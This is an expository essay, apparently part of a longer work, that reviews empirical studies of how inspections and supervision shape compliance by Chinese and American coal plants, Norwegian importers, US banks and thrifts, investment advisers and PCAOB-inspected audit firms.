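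*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compares plants' reported SO2 readings with satellite data for 35 plants that had few other power stations nearby. Where the limit was 200 mg/m³, reported SO2 fell by about 28%, and the satellite measurements fell by about 19%. In the regions with the strictest limit, reported SO2 fell by about 40%, but the satellite data showed no fall.

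The second comparison rests on only about seven plants, judging by the number of observations. The reported fall could have been anywhere from 4% to 62%, and the satellite data are consistent with a fall of up to 17%, so the two sources may not conflict. But other evidence points to false reporting. Plants in the strict regions sometimes had a few weeks of missing data, after which their reported compliance improved sharply, and the penalties for falsifying data had been lower than those for exceeding the limit. Plants may also have moved production to boilers that had no monitors. Falsifying data or moving production would have been cheaper than installing new equipment, and plants saved more by avoiding stricter limits.

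### What a visit leaves behind in Norway

The Norwegian regulator ran an experiment that allows a cleaner test of whether the effect of a visit lasts. In 2007 it began to enforce rules it had largely ignored, which covered hazardous substances in imported goods such as toys and electronics. It drew firms at random from about 2,000 importers, visited some, and required others to fill in the same form themselves and post it back.

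*Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle 2012) covers 534 audits. Inspectors found violations at 54% of the firms they visited, while only 30% of the firms that audited themselves reported any. The firms to be visited were chosen at random, so the gap must come mostly from violations that self-auditing firms left out of their reports, deliberately or not.

Of the firms audited in one year, 26% were in violation the next, compared with 41% of firms that had not been audited. A visit reduced the chance of a violation by 28 percentage points, and a self-audit reduced it by 12. Unlike the Chinese plants, these importers were still complying better a year later. Many were probably learning rules they had never had to think about, and they would still know those rules after the audit. Some may only have learned to fill in the form, since most of the follow-up audits were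 also self-audits.

The regulator also sent a random group of importers a letter announcing that it would audit more firms. Inspections and self-audits later found violations at 41% of the firms that got the letter and 33% of those that didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telle's explanation is that Norway, like many countries, usually begins with a warning. A firm that expects a second chance loses little by waiting until an inspector finds the violation, so a higher probability of inspection doesn't make the threat of punishment credible.

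### Five weeks without federal inspectors

On 22 December 2018 the US government shut down for 35 days and sent home about 95% of EPA's staff, including nearly 600 pollution inspectors. Zhang, Li and Khanna (2025), in *Monitoring and Enforcement and Environmental Compliance*, used the shutdown as a natural experiment, comparing the air around 204 coal plants with the air on the same dates in the five previous years.

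While inspectors were away during a government shutdown, particulate levels within three kilometres of coal plants were 15% to 20% higher than usual. They fell back when the inspectors returned. Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which chimney sensors record continuously, didn't rise. *Coal plants emitted more pollution during the last government shutdown* (2025), the economists' summary of their study, reports that weather, electricity output, the choice of boilers and the type of coal don't explain the rise in particulates. Plants remove particles with electrostatic precipitators, which attract them with an electric charge. Operators can turn the precipitators down immediately, leaving the plant more power to sell.

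The size of the increase is a little surprising. The satellite readings include particles from traffic and other factories near a plant, so if the estimate is right, the plants' own emissions must have risen by more than 20%, even though state inspectors were still at work. The direction is easier to trust, because a cold spell or a surge in demand should have raised the other two pollutants as well.

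Continuous readings were available in both China and the United States, but sulphur dioxide rose only in China. Penn State's *Power plants may emit more pollution during government shutdowns* notes that EPA has continuously monitored and enforced the American limits since 1995. An American plant that released too much sulphur dioxide in January could expect EPA to find the record in February and act on it. Inspectors sample particulates by hand, so a missed month left no record.

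### The relaxation of March 2020

On 26 March 2020, early in the pandemic, EPA told firms that it would relax enforcement. The memo from its head of enforcement, *COVID-19 Implications for EPA's Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Program* (Bodine, 2020), went to all the agency's "Governmental and Private Sector Partners", so managers could easily have heard of it. According to a summary on a paint industry website, *Memorandum* (2020), EPA did not generally expect to penalise missed monitoring, sampling, laboratory tests, training or reports if it agreed that COVID-19 was the cause and the firm could document this. The list didn't include pollution above the legal limit, but a plant that stops sampling produces no evidence that it has broken the limit.

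Persico and Kathryn Johnson, of American University, compared counties with six or more factories on the federal register of toxic releases with counties that had fewer. Pollution rose in both groups after the announcement, but it rose more in the counties with more factories. Brookings reports that those counties also had 39% more daily COVID-19 cases and 19% more deaths. EPA's administrator, Andrew Wheeler, dismissed the study, according to Canary Media's *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases*.

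Comparing the two groups removes any effect the pandemic had on all counties equally, but not effects that were different in industrial counties. Factories may have kept running while offices emptied, and short-staffed plants may have neglected their filters for reasons unrelated to inspection. The virus also spread easily in crowded workplaces, which could account for much of the difference in cases. The study is therefore weak evidence about perceived enforcement. A better test would check whether the rise in 2020 was confined to pollutants that aren't continuously recorded, as the rise during the shutdown was.

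EPA planned to end the policy on 31 August 2020, but its capacity had been shrinking for years. Zhang and colleagues report that its enforcement staff fell by more than 20% and its inspections by a third between 2007 and 2018, and that the agency has lost many more staff since January 2025. During another shutdown in October 2025, Khanna warned that coal plants could be polluting more again (Wittenberg, 2025, *Coal pollution rose in last shutdown as EPA inspections stopped*). Continuous monitoring of particulates would make such lapses matter less. A 2024 EPA rule required it at coal plants, but in April 2025 a presidential proclamation gave 47 companies two more years to comply.

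### What a firm can switch off

After an EPA violation, American power plants use both temporary and lasting remedies. Foroughi, Hamisheh Bahar and Ng (2024) found that the plants generated less electricity and burned less coal or switched to better fuel, but also installed scrubbers, upgraded their pollution controls and invested in more efficient generators.

| Precaution | Cost of keeping it up | Can the firm undo it? |
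|---|---|---|
| Cutting output | Lost sales | Yes, and it can make up the output later |
| Buying cleaner fuel | Higher fuel bills | Yes, with the next delivery |
| Running a scrubber or precipitator | Energy and labour | Yes, almost at once |
| Installing a scrubber | Little, if it stands idle | No, but it can leave it off |
| Installing a more efficient generator | None, as it saves fuel | No, and it has no reason to |

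Short campaigns mostly affect the first three rows. To see why, suppose a scrubber costs $1 million to install and $10,000 a week to run. A plant that isn't using one can expect fines of $30,000 a week while inspectors are in the province and none at other times. During a five-week campaign, a plant that already owns a scrubber saves $20,000 a week by running it, then turns it off when the campaign ends. A plant without one would recover only $100,000 of the $1 million by building it, so it pays the fines. It would have to expect at least 50 weeks of scrutiny to recover the full cost. High priority status under the US Clean Air Act comes closer to providing such long scrutiny, because it lasts until the plant fixes the problem.

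Once the scrubber is built, the $1 million is spent whatever the plant does, so any expected fine above $10,000 a week is enough to keep the scrubber running. Earlier enforcement therefore makes later enforcement easier but doesn't replace it.

A regulator can also reward plants for installing pollution controls without checking that they use them. China let plants with scrubbers sell their electricity at a higher price, and it is unclear whether anyone checked that the scrubbers were on. Measuring how much plants had spent on equipment would have the same flaw, since a scrubber costs the same to buy whether or not the plant runs it.

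## Bank and investment adviser supervision by strict and lenient regulators

The Chinese inspection campaign and the American government shutdown changed enforcement for only a few weeks. In American finance, some regulators have for years enforced the same rules more strictly than others, and some firms can choose their regulator. Economists have studied four cases in which a timetable, an office move or a firm's size determined how closely regulators watched the firm. They measured banks' capital, loans and failures, and clients' complaints about investment advisers. None of the studies was designed to measure spending on precautions, though one reports banks' general expenses.

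A bank's precautions differ from a factory's. A bank can hold more capital (money from its owners that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything), admit sooner that loans have gone bad, turn away risky borrowers or hire more risk managers. Only the last is clearly precautionary investment, but any of them can lower profits in the short run. Deposit insurance weakens a bank's own reasons to take these precautions. Insured depositors have little reason to leave a reckless bank, so the bank loses less by being reckless. In the simple model of a safety budget, the expected penalty matters most when the firm's own losses are small.

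### Examiners who take turns

Since the mid-1990s, state and federal agencies have taken turns examining most American banks with a state charter, usually 12 or 18 months apart. The federal agency is either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Congress wanted to spare banks two examinations in the same year. The timetable doesn't depend on a bank's health, so if federal examiners consistently judge the same banks more harshly than state examiners do, the difference should come from the examiners.

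Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (best) to 5, which affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may open branches or merge. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared the ratings of 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades but 45% of the upgrades. On average they rated a bank about 0.1 points worse than state examiners did. That gap is small on a five-point scale, but it was about a third of the usual variation in a bank's rating over time. It was widest in ratings of management quality, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

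Banks also reported different figures when a federal examiner was in charge.

| Measure | Average | Change under a federal examiner (percentage points) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | 16.1% | +0.07 | −0.01 to +0.14 |
| Bad loans, as a share of all loans | 1.16% | +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.06 |
| Expenses, as a share of revenue | 67.1% | +0.32 | +0.14 to +0.50 |
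| Profit, as a share of assets | 0.96% | −0.017 | −0.029 to −0.005 |
| Loan growth | 2.96% | −0.05 | −0.15 to +0.05 |

The rise in capital is tiny and could be due to chance. Bad loans rose by about 3% of their usual level, probably because banks admitted to bad loans they already had, not because a stricter examiner led them to lend to worse borrowers.

The rise in expenses is the closest evidence of precautionary investment in the four studies. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the fall in profits mostly to money that banks set aside for loan losses and to running costs, chiefly salaries. Those salaries may have paid both for staff who made the bank safer and for staff who answered the examiners' questions.

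Bank managers knew roughly when federal examiners would come. Expenses, profits and reported bad loans began to shift in the two quarters before the examiners arrived, though capital hardly changed. Agarwal and colleagues call this window-dressing. It also means managers were responding to the strictness they expected, before any examiner told them to change anything.

A manager who expects a strict examiner next year gains little by relaxing this year, so the differences in the table probably understate what a permanently strict or lenient regulator would do. Evidence from the start of the rotation gives some support for this. Before then, many banks faced both examiners every year, and afterwards they faced one at a time. Compared with similar banks whose supervision hadn't changed, their ratings improved by 0.08 points and their reported bad loans fell by 0.15 percentage points, about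 four times the difference in the table. This evidence is weaker than that from the rotation itself because the comparison banks had national charters or were savings institutions.

State examiners were most lenient when the local economy was weak. When state unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings widened by about half. The gap was narrower where states spent more of their budget on training or had more experienced examiners, but the number of examiners per bank made no detectable difference. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that corruption caused the gap. States whose examiners often left for jobs in finance were, if anything, stricter.

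Banks with a wide gap between their state and federal ratings were also more likely to become "problem banks" later, meaning banks rated 4 or 5. A gap one standard deviation wider was associated with a 40% higher chance of this. This doesn't prove that leniency weakened the banks, because a local recession would make state examiners more lenient and weaken banks at the same time.

### When the supervisors quit

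For two years in the 1980s, thrifts in five southern states had almost no supervisors. Thrifts were savings institutions that mainly took deposits and made home loans. Regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them, and in 1983 the one for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas within a few months. Politicians in Texas had wanted the move since the 1950s, and its strongest opponent, an Arkansas senator, had died in 1977. The move was unrelated to the condition of the region's thrifts.

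Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, report that 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned rather than move. Most of the rest were clerical staff, and only two were field agents, who split a district of 550,000 square miles and almost 500 thrifts. Later in the decade, three thrifts per supervisor was considered normal.

Examiners employed from Washington still read the thrifts' accounts, though less often. They mostly checked for technical breaches of the rules and couldn't order a thrift to write down a loan or set money aside for losses. Supervisors judged whether a thrift's loans were sound and pressed its directors to fix problems. The supervisors' departure made it less likely that anyone would notice a violation and much less likely that anyone would act on it.

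The rules stayed the same. Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 had already let thrifts everywhere move beyond home loans into riskier property lending. Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered thrifts in the district with those elsewhere, which faced identical rules. Without supervisors, thrifts there raised the share of their assets in risky real estate by about 7 percentage points. They also grew faster and used accounting tricks to inflate their reported capital.

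Seven percentage points is a lot for an institution with little capital. Suppose a thrift's capital is 3% of its assets. If it puts an extra 7% of its assets into risky property and loses 43% of that money, it has lost all its capital.

Many thrifts failed in the crisis that began soon afterwards. Kandrac and Schlusche found that the extra risk made thrifts in the district more likely to fail and made their failures more expensive for taxpayers. The published version of their paper, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), explains that the failures cost more because regulators took longer to close insolvent thrifts and the government insurance fund had to take on more of their bad assets.

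A slump in the Texas economy could have caused some of the failures, but it would have hurt commercial banks too. The economists found none of these patterns among the region's commercial banks, which had a different supervisor that had not lost its staff, so the regional economy probably doesn't explain the result.

In 1986, regulators in Washington sent 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks of intensive examinations, according to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*. Kandrac and Schlusche found in a 2017 draft of their paper that the extra risk-taking then stopped. The damage outlasted the lapse in supervision because a thrift can't take back a loan it has already made, unlike a power plant, which can switch its scrubber back on when inspectors return.

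This is the clearest evidence in finance that firms take more risk when they expect nobody to stop them, but it is an extreme case. Thrifts had just gained new freedom to take risks, and many had so little capital that their owners had little left to lose. A sound company with more to lose would probably respond less to the same loss of supervision.

### A large bank among small ones

The Federal Reserve's twelve regional Reserve Banks each supervise the bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) in their own district, and they watch the largest ones most closely. A company that ranks third in a district of small banks might rank only fifteenth in a district of large ones. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, reports that the five largest companies in a district get 15% to 50% more supervisory hours than companies of similar size that are not among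 the top five in their district.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, matched the top-ranked companies in each district with similar, lower-ranked companies elsewhere. Bad loans made up a 15% to 25% smaller share of lending at the top-ranked companies, and their earnings were steadier, especially in downturns. The economists estimate that 20% more supervisory hours makes earnings 9% to 10% less volatile, which lowers the risk of failure about as much as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital would.

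This seems to conflict with the rotation study, in which stricter examiners raised reported bad loans. Timing probably explains the difference. A strict examiner who arrives for a year exposes bad loans the bank already has, while a bank that expects close attention every year makes fewer bad loans to begin with. Anyone judging a regulator by the problems reported in its first year could easily mistake more honest reporting for poor supervision.

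The matching is weaker evidence than a fixed timetable or a sudden loss of staff. The leading bank in a district may have more loyal customers or less competition, which would also make its business safer. Hirtle and colleagues matched companies on their share of local deposits, among other things, but accept that they can't fully rule this out.

They also can't tell which of the supervisors' actions made the difference. One possibility is that supervisors ask for detailed information about risk, and banks invest in data systems to provide it. Another is that supervision gives a bank's risk managers more influence over its other executives. The first would be precautionary investment, while the second might cost almost nothing.

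### Investment advisers under state oversight

Banks in the rotation know that a stricter examiner will be back within a couple of years. About 2,100 investment advisory firms had no such return to expect when they moved from the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to state regulators in 2012. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis, transferred firms managing $25 million to $100 million because the SEC needed staff to oversee hedge funds and other private funds. The rules didn't change, and advisers still had a legal duty to put their clients' interests first.

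Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019), in *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?*, compared these firms with others managing less than $1 billion that stayed with the SEC. About 1.07% of individual advisers received a client complaint in an average year. After the move, the rate at the transferred firms rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points relative to the others, or about 30% to 40% of the average. Complaints were falling across the industry as the financial crisis receded, from 1.7% of advisers in 2009 to 0.7% in 2014, so they probably fell less at the transferred firms rather than rising.

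Complaints about breaches of advisers' duty to clients increased, as did those claiming losses of $100,000 or more, but allegations of fraud didn't rise detectably. Advisers seem to have become more careless or self-interested rather than more criminal.

Complaints are an imperfect measure of bad advice. Reuter (2018), a Boston College economist who discussed the study at a conference, pointed out that a change of regulator can affect the chance that misconduct is discovered as well as the amount of misconduct. If state regulators were better at drawing out complaints, the number of complaints would rise even if advisers behaved the same.

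Charoenwong and colleagues found a pattern that doesn't fit that explanation. Complaints rose more in states whose regulators had fewer staff, lower salaries or slower budget growth, and the increase was concentrated among advisers who worked more than 50 miles from the state regulator. They estimate that the increase would disappear in a state with about two regulatory staff for every five advisory firms, though few states had that many.

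Almost all of the increase in complaints came at firms that mainly served clients who were not wealthy. This makes it less likely that clients complained more because they knew the regulator was doing less. Wealthy and experienced clients are the most likely to know who regulates their adviser, so their complaints should have risen most. Within firms, the increase came from advisers with past complaints. Weaker oversight seems to have mattered most where the adviser was already inclined to behave badly and the client was least able to notice.

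The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The SEC stopped supervising thousands of small firms and began supervising hedge funds, so its oversight of the firms it kept may have changed too. The study didn't measure what firms spent on compliance staff or training.

### Firms that choose their regulator

Neither the advisory firms nor the thrifts whose supervisors quit had a say in the change. Banks have more choice over who supervises them because they can choose a state or national charter. State examiners and one of two federal agencies supervise state-chartered banks, while the federal Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises nationally chartered banks.

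In the simple model of a safety budget, consider the firm with private losses of $8 million and a possible fine of $100 million. Under a strict regulator that catches 17% of failures, it spends $4 million on safety and expects another $5 million in fines and accident losses, for a total of $9 million. Under a lenient regulator that catches 1%, it spends $2 million and expects to lose $3 million, for a total of $5 million. The firm would therefore pay up to $4 million to switch to the lenient regulator. If it switched, its safety spending would halve and the strict regulator's efforts would no longer affect it.

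In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide left the OCC and the Federal Reserve for the Office of Thrift Supervision. Agarwal and colleagues, drawing on the official inquiry into the financial crisis, say that Countrywide moved because the OCC was scrutinising its property appraisals and the Federal Reserve disliked one of its riskier types of mortgage. The Office of Thrift Supervision also oversaw Washington Mutual, whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. A congressional investigation put much of the blame on disputes between that office and the FDIC, which delayed corrective action.

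More ordinary banks may behave in a similar way. New and relocating banks were more common in states whose examiners were lenient compared with federal ones. But a rush of new banks could instead have left state examiners too busy to be strict. Hirtle and colleagues cite the economist Marcelo Rezende's finding that banks switching between state and national charters typically get a better rating from their new supervisor. But some may have waited to switch until their finances had improved.

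Banks also choose charters for reasons other than leniency. Small banks like state charters because the fees are lower and the regulators are easier to reach. Large banks often prefer a national charter so that they don't have to deal with a different regulator in every state. Supporters of the system argue that competition between regulators gets rid of unnecessary rules. Critics, including Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve in the 1970s, have warned of a "competition for laxity".

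Fees can also give a regulator a reason to be lenient with firms. State agencies charge banks according to their assets, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC don't charge for examinations. Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were especially lenient with large banks, which pay the most. Large banks also employ more people and are harder to examine, so fees may not explain the leniency.

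If a regulator relaxes its standards for everyone to keep the firms that could leave, even firms that can't choose their regulator may benefit. The same problem could arise wherever jurisdictions with different enforcement compete for the same companies, including AI developers.

### What strict supervision costs

Banks often complain that supervision is a burden, and some evidence supports them. In the rotation study, profits were about 2% lower under federal examiners. Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz (2022) studied 91 bank holding companies around a 2018 law that freed some large banks from certain rules (*Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk*). The freed banks had lower compliance costs and higher profits afterwards, but they also took more risk. Because the study measured the effects of having fewer rules, it is better evidence on the cost of regulation than on the cost of inspection.

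Other studies find that closer supervision helps the banks themselves. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* (Bisetti, 2019) found that it makes banks more valuable, apparently because shareholders can spend less on monitoring managers when a regulator does it. Hirtle and colleagues cite a study by Rezende and Jason Wu, which found that banks required to undergo more frequent examinations had higher profits and smaller loan losses. They also cite research showing that banks became riskier and less profitable after nearby supervisory offices closed. These findings resemble Watson's account of American workplaces, in which enforcement pushes managers towards precautions that would have paid for themselves.

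The more serious objection is that strict supervision may hurt people outside the bank by cutting off useful loans. Hirtle and colleagues list six studies of how examiner toughness affects lending, and most find that tougher standards go with slower loan growth or stricter lending criteria.

Their own study found no significant slowdown at the companies that got more attention. The rotation study found none either, and its estimate is precise enough to rule out a fall of more than about 5% in the growth rate. But a strict examiner who stays for a year has little time to change a bank's lending, and the rotation covered only banks with a good rating at their last examination. Supervisors are more likely to press a weak bank to lend less, so the earlier studies could be right about weak banks even if strict supervision doesn't slow growth at healthy ones.

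Slower lending isn't always harmful, though, because turning down a loan can itself be a precaution. The unsupervised thrifts in Texas and its neighbours grew faster than others, and the loans behind that growth contributed to their failure. To tell whether strict supervision does harm, researchers would need to know whether rejected borrowers would have repaid, but banks have no repayment records for loans they never made.

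## Inspecting the auditors of listed companies

An auditor checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether investors can rely on them. Extra hours of checking lower the chance of missing a serious error, so they are this industry's precautionary investment. Audit firms record the hours their staff spend on each client, whereas banks keep no record of the care they take in refusing a loan. An American regulator has collected these hours from the largest audit firms, and the data show fairly directly how inspections affect effort.

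The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB, or the Board) regulates the auditors of listed companies. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, partly because auditors had grown too close to the clients that hire and pay them. Until then, audit firms had reviewed one another's work.

### What the Board inspects and publishes

The Board inspects every firm that audits companies listed in the United States, every year if the firm has more than 100 such clients and at least every three years otherwise. An audit firm is therefore far more likely to be inspected than an American factory, though the chance that any one of its audits is reviewed is much lower. At each of the largest firms, inspectors review about 50 of roughly 1,000 audits a year, according to Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly*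 (2018). They choose most of these for their risk and some at random.

Inspectors read the audit team's files and interview its members. If they conclude that the team didn't gather enough evidence for its opinion, they report a deficiency in the public part of the inspection report, which names the audit firm but not the client. Criticism of the firm's quality control goes into a second part, which the Board publishes only if the firm fails to fix the problem within a year.

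The Board can also fine firms and individuals or bar them from auditing listed companies. But its PCAOB inspection procedures for 2026 state that a reported deficiency is not a finding that the firm has done anything punishable. Much of the cost of a bad report falls on individual auditors, through lower pay and fewer promotions, according to interviews cited by DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*

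*Insights into auditor public oversight boards* (Hanlon and Shroff, 2022) surveyed 170 inspectors from 20 countries. Most believed that auditors often changed their procedures in response to feedback, and they thought auditors did so to avoid public criticism and enforcement. But inspectors have a reason to think well of their own influence, so auditors' actual behavior is better evidence.

### Auditors the inspectors couldn't reach

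When foreign companies list their shares in the United States, their auditors come under the Board's rules. Some governments refused to let the Board's inspectors in. China, for example, didn't give them full access until 2022. Auditors under the same American rules therefore faced either some chance of inspection or none, depending on their country. Researchers can't make this comparison among American auditors of listed companies, because the Board inspects all of them.

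Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors that PCAOB inspectors could reach with auditors they couldn't. Auditors within reach issued more going-concern opinions, which warn that a client may not survive the coming year. They also reported more material weaknesses, which are flaws in a client's financial controls serious enough to let a large error through. Their clients did less earnings management, which means using accounting choices to make profits look better than they are. The two groups had looked alike before inspections began, and the difference appeared both in countries that had their own audit regulator and in countries that didn't.

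An auditor worried about inspectors might issue more warnings to be safe, whether or not the client deserved them. The fall in earnings management is harder to explain that way, because the clients' published figures changed too. Still, governments that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways that began to matter at about the same time.

Lamoreaux's comparison combines the threat of inspection with the inspections themselves, since auditors within the Board's reach got both. Two other studies tried to separate them by looking at companies outside the United States that weren't listed there but shared an auditor with companies that were. The Board can inspect such an auditor but has no power over its audits of companies not listed in the United States. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied such companies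 in 55 countries and found that an auditor's first inspection improved its audits of them by more than the threat alone had. *Audit Regulation and Debt Financing*, which studied companies' borrowing, found that the threat mattered more than the inspection.

The two results may be compatible. Lenders may trust an auditor's clients more once they learn that the auditor is subject to inspection, which can be long before anyone visits, but the auditor may only learn what it has been doing wrong when the inspectors arrive.

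### What a clean report is worth to clients

*Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff, 2019) uses the same overlap to test whether inspecting auditors affects the companies they audit. Companies whose auditor received a report with no deficiencies raised extra capital worth 1.4% of their assets and increased their investment by 0.5% of assets. For a company with $1 billion in assets, that is $14 million of new money and $5 million of extra spending on the business (not on precautions).

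Shroff suggests that loan contracts are part of the explanation. After inspections, lenders made more use of financial covenants, in which a borrower promises, for example, to keep its debt below some multiple of its profits. Such a promise gives a lender little protection if it doesn't believe the accounts. The borrowing study instead found fewer and looser covenants where the Board had access, so the mechanism is uncertain.

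If clients can borrow more after their auditor receives a clean inspection report, the auditor has a commercial reason to earn one. In the simple model of a safety budget, this raises the audit firm's private loss from careless work. This incentive seems weaker in the United States, where investors already trusted auditors more. DeFond and Lennox cite evidence that American audit firms don't lose significant market share after a bad report, and auditors have said in interviews that clients take little interest in the details of the reports.

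### Hours after a deficiency and after a clean inspection

Daniel Aobdia, an accounting professor then at Northwestern University, spent two years at the Board with access to its confidential data. The data covered inspections from 2003 to 2013 and, for the eight largest firms, the hours staff of each rank worked on each audit from 2008 onward.

After inspectors reported a deficiency in an audit, the firm spent 9% more hours on that client the next year than on clients whose audits the inspectors hadn't reviewed. The hours of partners, the firm's most senior staff, rose by 20%. Two years later, fewer of these clients had to restate, or correct, their published accounts. Firms also put more hours into uninspected audits by the same office or partner, just as OSHA inspections changed behaviour at workplaces that weren't visited.

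When an audit passed inspection, the quality of the next year's audit fell, and hours fell the year after that. Passing makes another review of the same audit less likely, and the firm learns that it may be doing more than it needs to. Firms that specialised in the client's industry showed no such decline, probably because their clients were paying for better work.

About 72% of inspected audits passed. At that rate, a firm with 50 inspected audits would pass 36 and fail 14. If the audits are of similar size, a 3.5% fall in hours on the 36 would cancel a 9% rise on the 14, and a larger fall would reduce the total hours spent on inspected audits. Kellogg Insight reports that Aobdia nevertheless thinks the overall effect is positive, and the extra hours on audits that inspectors never saw are a good reason to agree.

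Harrington's lists predict something similar, with firms easing off when they are in good standing. Liu and Matsuno (2026), in *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort*, apply the idea to audit firms. Leaving out random variation in costs, their model implies that a firm works hard if

η < q(π₀ − π₁)(θ + δD).

Here η is the cost of the extra work and q is the chance that inspectors find and report a flaw if there is one. Careful work cuts the chance of a flaw from π₀ to π₁. A reported flaw costs the firm θ now. The closer scrutiny that follows costs it D from the next period, and δ discounts D to the present.

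Suppose extra work cuts the chance of a flaw from 50% to 10%, and a reported deficiency costs the firm $1 million, including the effects of later scrutiny. If inspectors would catch 60% of flaws, the extra work is worth up to $240,000 to the firm. If a clean record lowers the catch rate to 30%, it is worth up to $120,000. Liu and Matsuno plan to measure how much of auditors' effort comes from fear of the current inspection (θ) and how much from fear of later scrutiny (D), but have so far published only the design.

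Audit firms also check their own work, with similar results. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* reports that these checks are often predictable and that teams concentrate their effort on the audits that will be checked. Effort returns to its earlier level after a good rating, while a bad rating leads the team to work harder on that client in later years. Aobdia suggests that the Board select audits more randomly, so that a team that has just passed would be less sure of avoiding another inspection.

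### Paperwork or better audits

Audit firms have long complained that many deficiencies are missing documents or honest differences of judgement. If so, a firm could satisfy the inspectors by filling in more forms, and its extra hours and higher fees would not benefit investors. The Board replies that a missing document counts as a deficiency only if the firm has no other persuasive evidence that it did the work.

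DeFond and Lennox tested the complaint on audits of internal control, in which an auditor judges whether a client's safeguards against accounting errors work. An auditor that finds a material weakness must issue an adverse opinion. Among clients of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), the share with adverse opinions fell from 10% in 2005 to 1.9% in 2010, and regulators suspected that auditors had stopped looking hard enough. In 2010 the Board told inspectors to concentrate on these audits.

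| Big Four firms | Inspected audits with internal control deficiencies | Clients given an adverse opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| 2011 | 14.6% | 2.5% |
| 2012 | 23.4% | 2.8% |
| 2013 | 32.7% | 3.6% |

The table alone proves little, because clients' controls might have been getting worse. DeFond and Lennox therefore compared firms whose deficiency rates changed by different amounts. At Grant Thornton, for example, the rate rose from 3% to 48% over these years, but at McGladrey only from 6% to 9%. After allowing for lasting differences between firms and for shared trends, they estimated that going from a low deficiency rate (2.7%) to a high one (38.5%) raised the chance of an adverse opinion from 2.0% to 5.2%.

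More complete files wouldn't have produced more adverse opinions. Auditors also didn't seem to be issuing the extra opinions just to please inspectors, since clients that later had to correct their accounts were at least as likely to receive them as other clients were. Deficiencies unrelated to internal control made no difference to these opinions, so firms were fixing the specific fault that inspectors had found. The published version by Defond and Lennox (2017) reaches the same conclusions.

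The sample contains 13,933 opinions, but eight firms issued 94% of them, so most of the evidence comes from 32 inspection reports. The Board inspects every American firm in the sample, so the study shows the effect of a harsh report compared with a mild one, but can't show what would happen without inspections.

Fees are weaker evidence of effort, because a firm might charge more for paperwork or do extra work it can't charge for. Fees rose after reports with more internal control deficiencies, but only at the firms the Board inspects every year. In one set of interviews, 12 of 18 auditors said the cost of fixing deficiencies was hard to pass on to clients. Smaller firms issued more adverse opinions after critical reports, so they probably did some of the extra work at their own expense.

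Aobdia's partner hours are better evidence, because firms usually leave paperwork to junior staff, though partners may have spent some of those hours preparing for the inspectors' return. The later fall in corrected accounts suggests that much of the work was useful, but inspectors choose risky audits, which may have had more room to improve. DeFond and Lennox leave open whether the improvement is worth the cost.

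### Fewer deficiencies at a weaker Board

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the Board, but the Senate removed the provision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the Board, has since replaced all but one of its members, reduced its budget and made it cut staff. Umesh (2026) reports the Board's latest plans in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*. The Board has also voted to relax its new standard for firms' quality control (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*).

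In August 2026 the Board published the results of its 2025 inspections. Inspectors reported deficiencies in 8% of the Big Four audits they reviewed, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in both 2022 and 2023. At EY the rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years.

In Liu and Matsuno's model, the rate of reported deficiencies is the chance that an audit is flawed (π) multiplied by the chance that inspectors find and report the flaw (q). A fall from 20% to 8% could mean that the share of audits with flaws fell by 60%, that the share of flaws the Board found and reported fell by 60%, or some of both. The rise from 2010 to 2013 was ambiguous in the same way, though closer inspection clearly explains much of it.

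*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) suggests that leniency may explain the fall in the firms' deficiency rate. The chance that luck in the choice of audits produced the fall is about 1 in 14,000, and the earlier trend would have given a rate of 14% to 17%. The Board had published a study explaining a smaller improvement a year earlier, but it offered no explanation this time. The dates of the four reports are spread over nine weeks, which would fit some firms having persuaded the Board to drop findings. The commentary admits that this is speculation, because the law keeps such challenges secret.

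The 2025 inspections covered audits of 2024 accounts, and auditors had finished most of that work by early 2025, before the SEC replaced the Board's members. If a weaker Board is making auditors less careful, the effect should appear in later audits. Corrections to accounts would be a better test than the Board's reports, because inspectors don't decide how many corrections there are. DeFond and Lennox found that half of companies' corrections came within about six months, so most of those for 2024 should be public by now.

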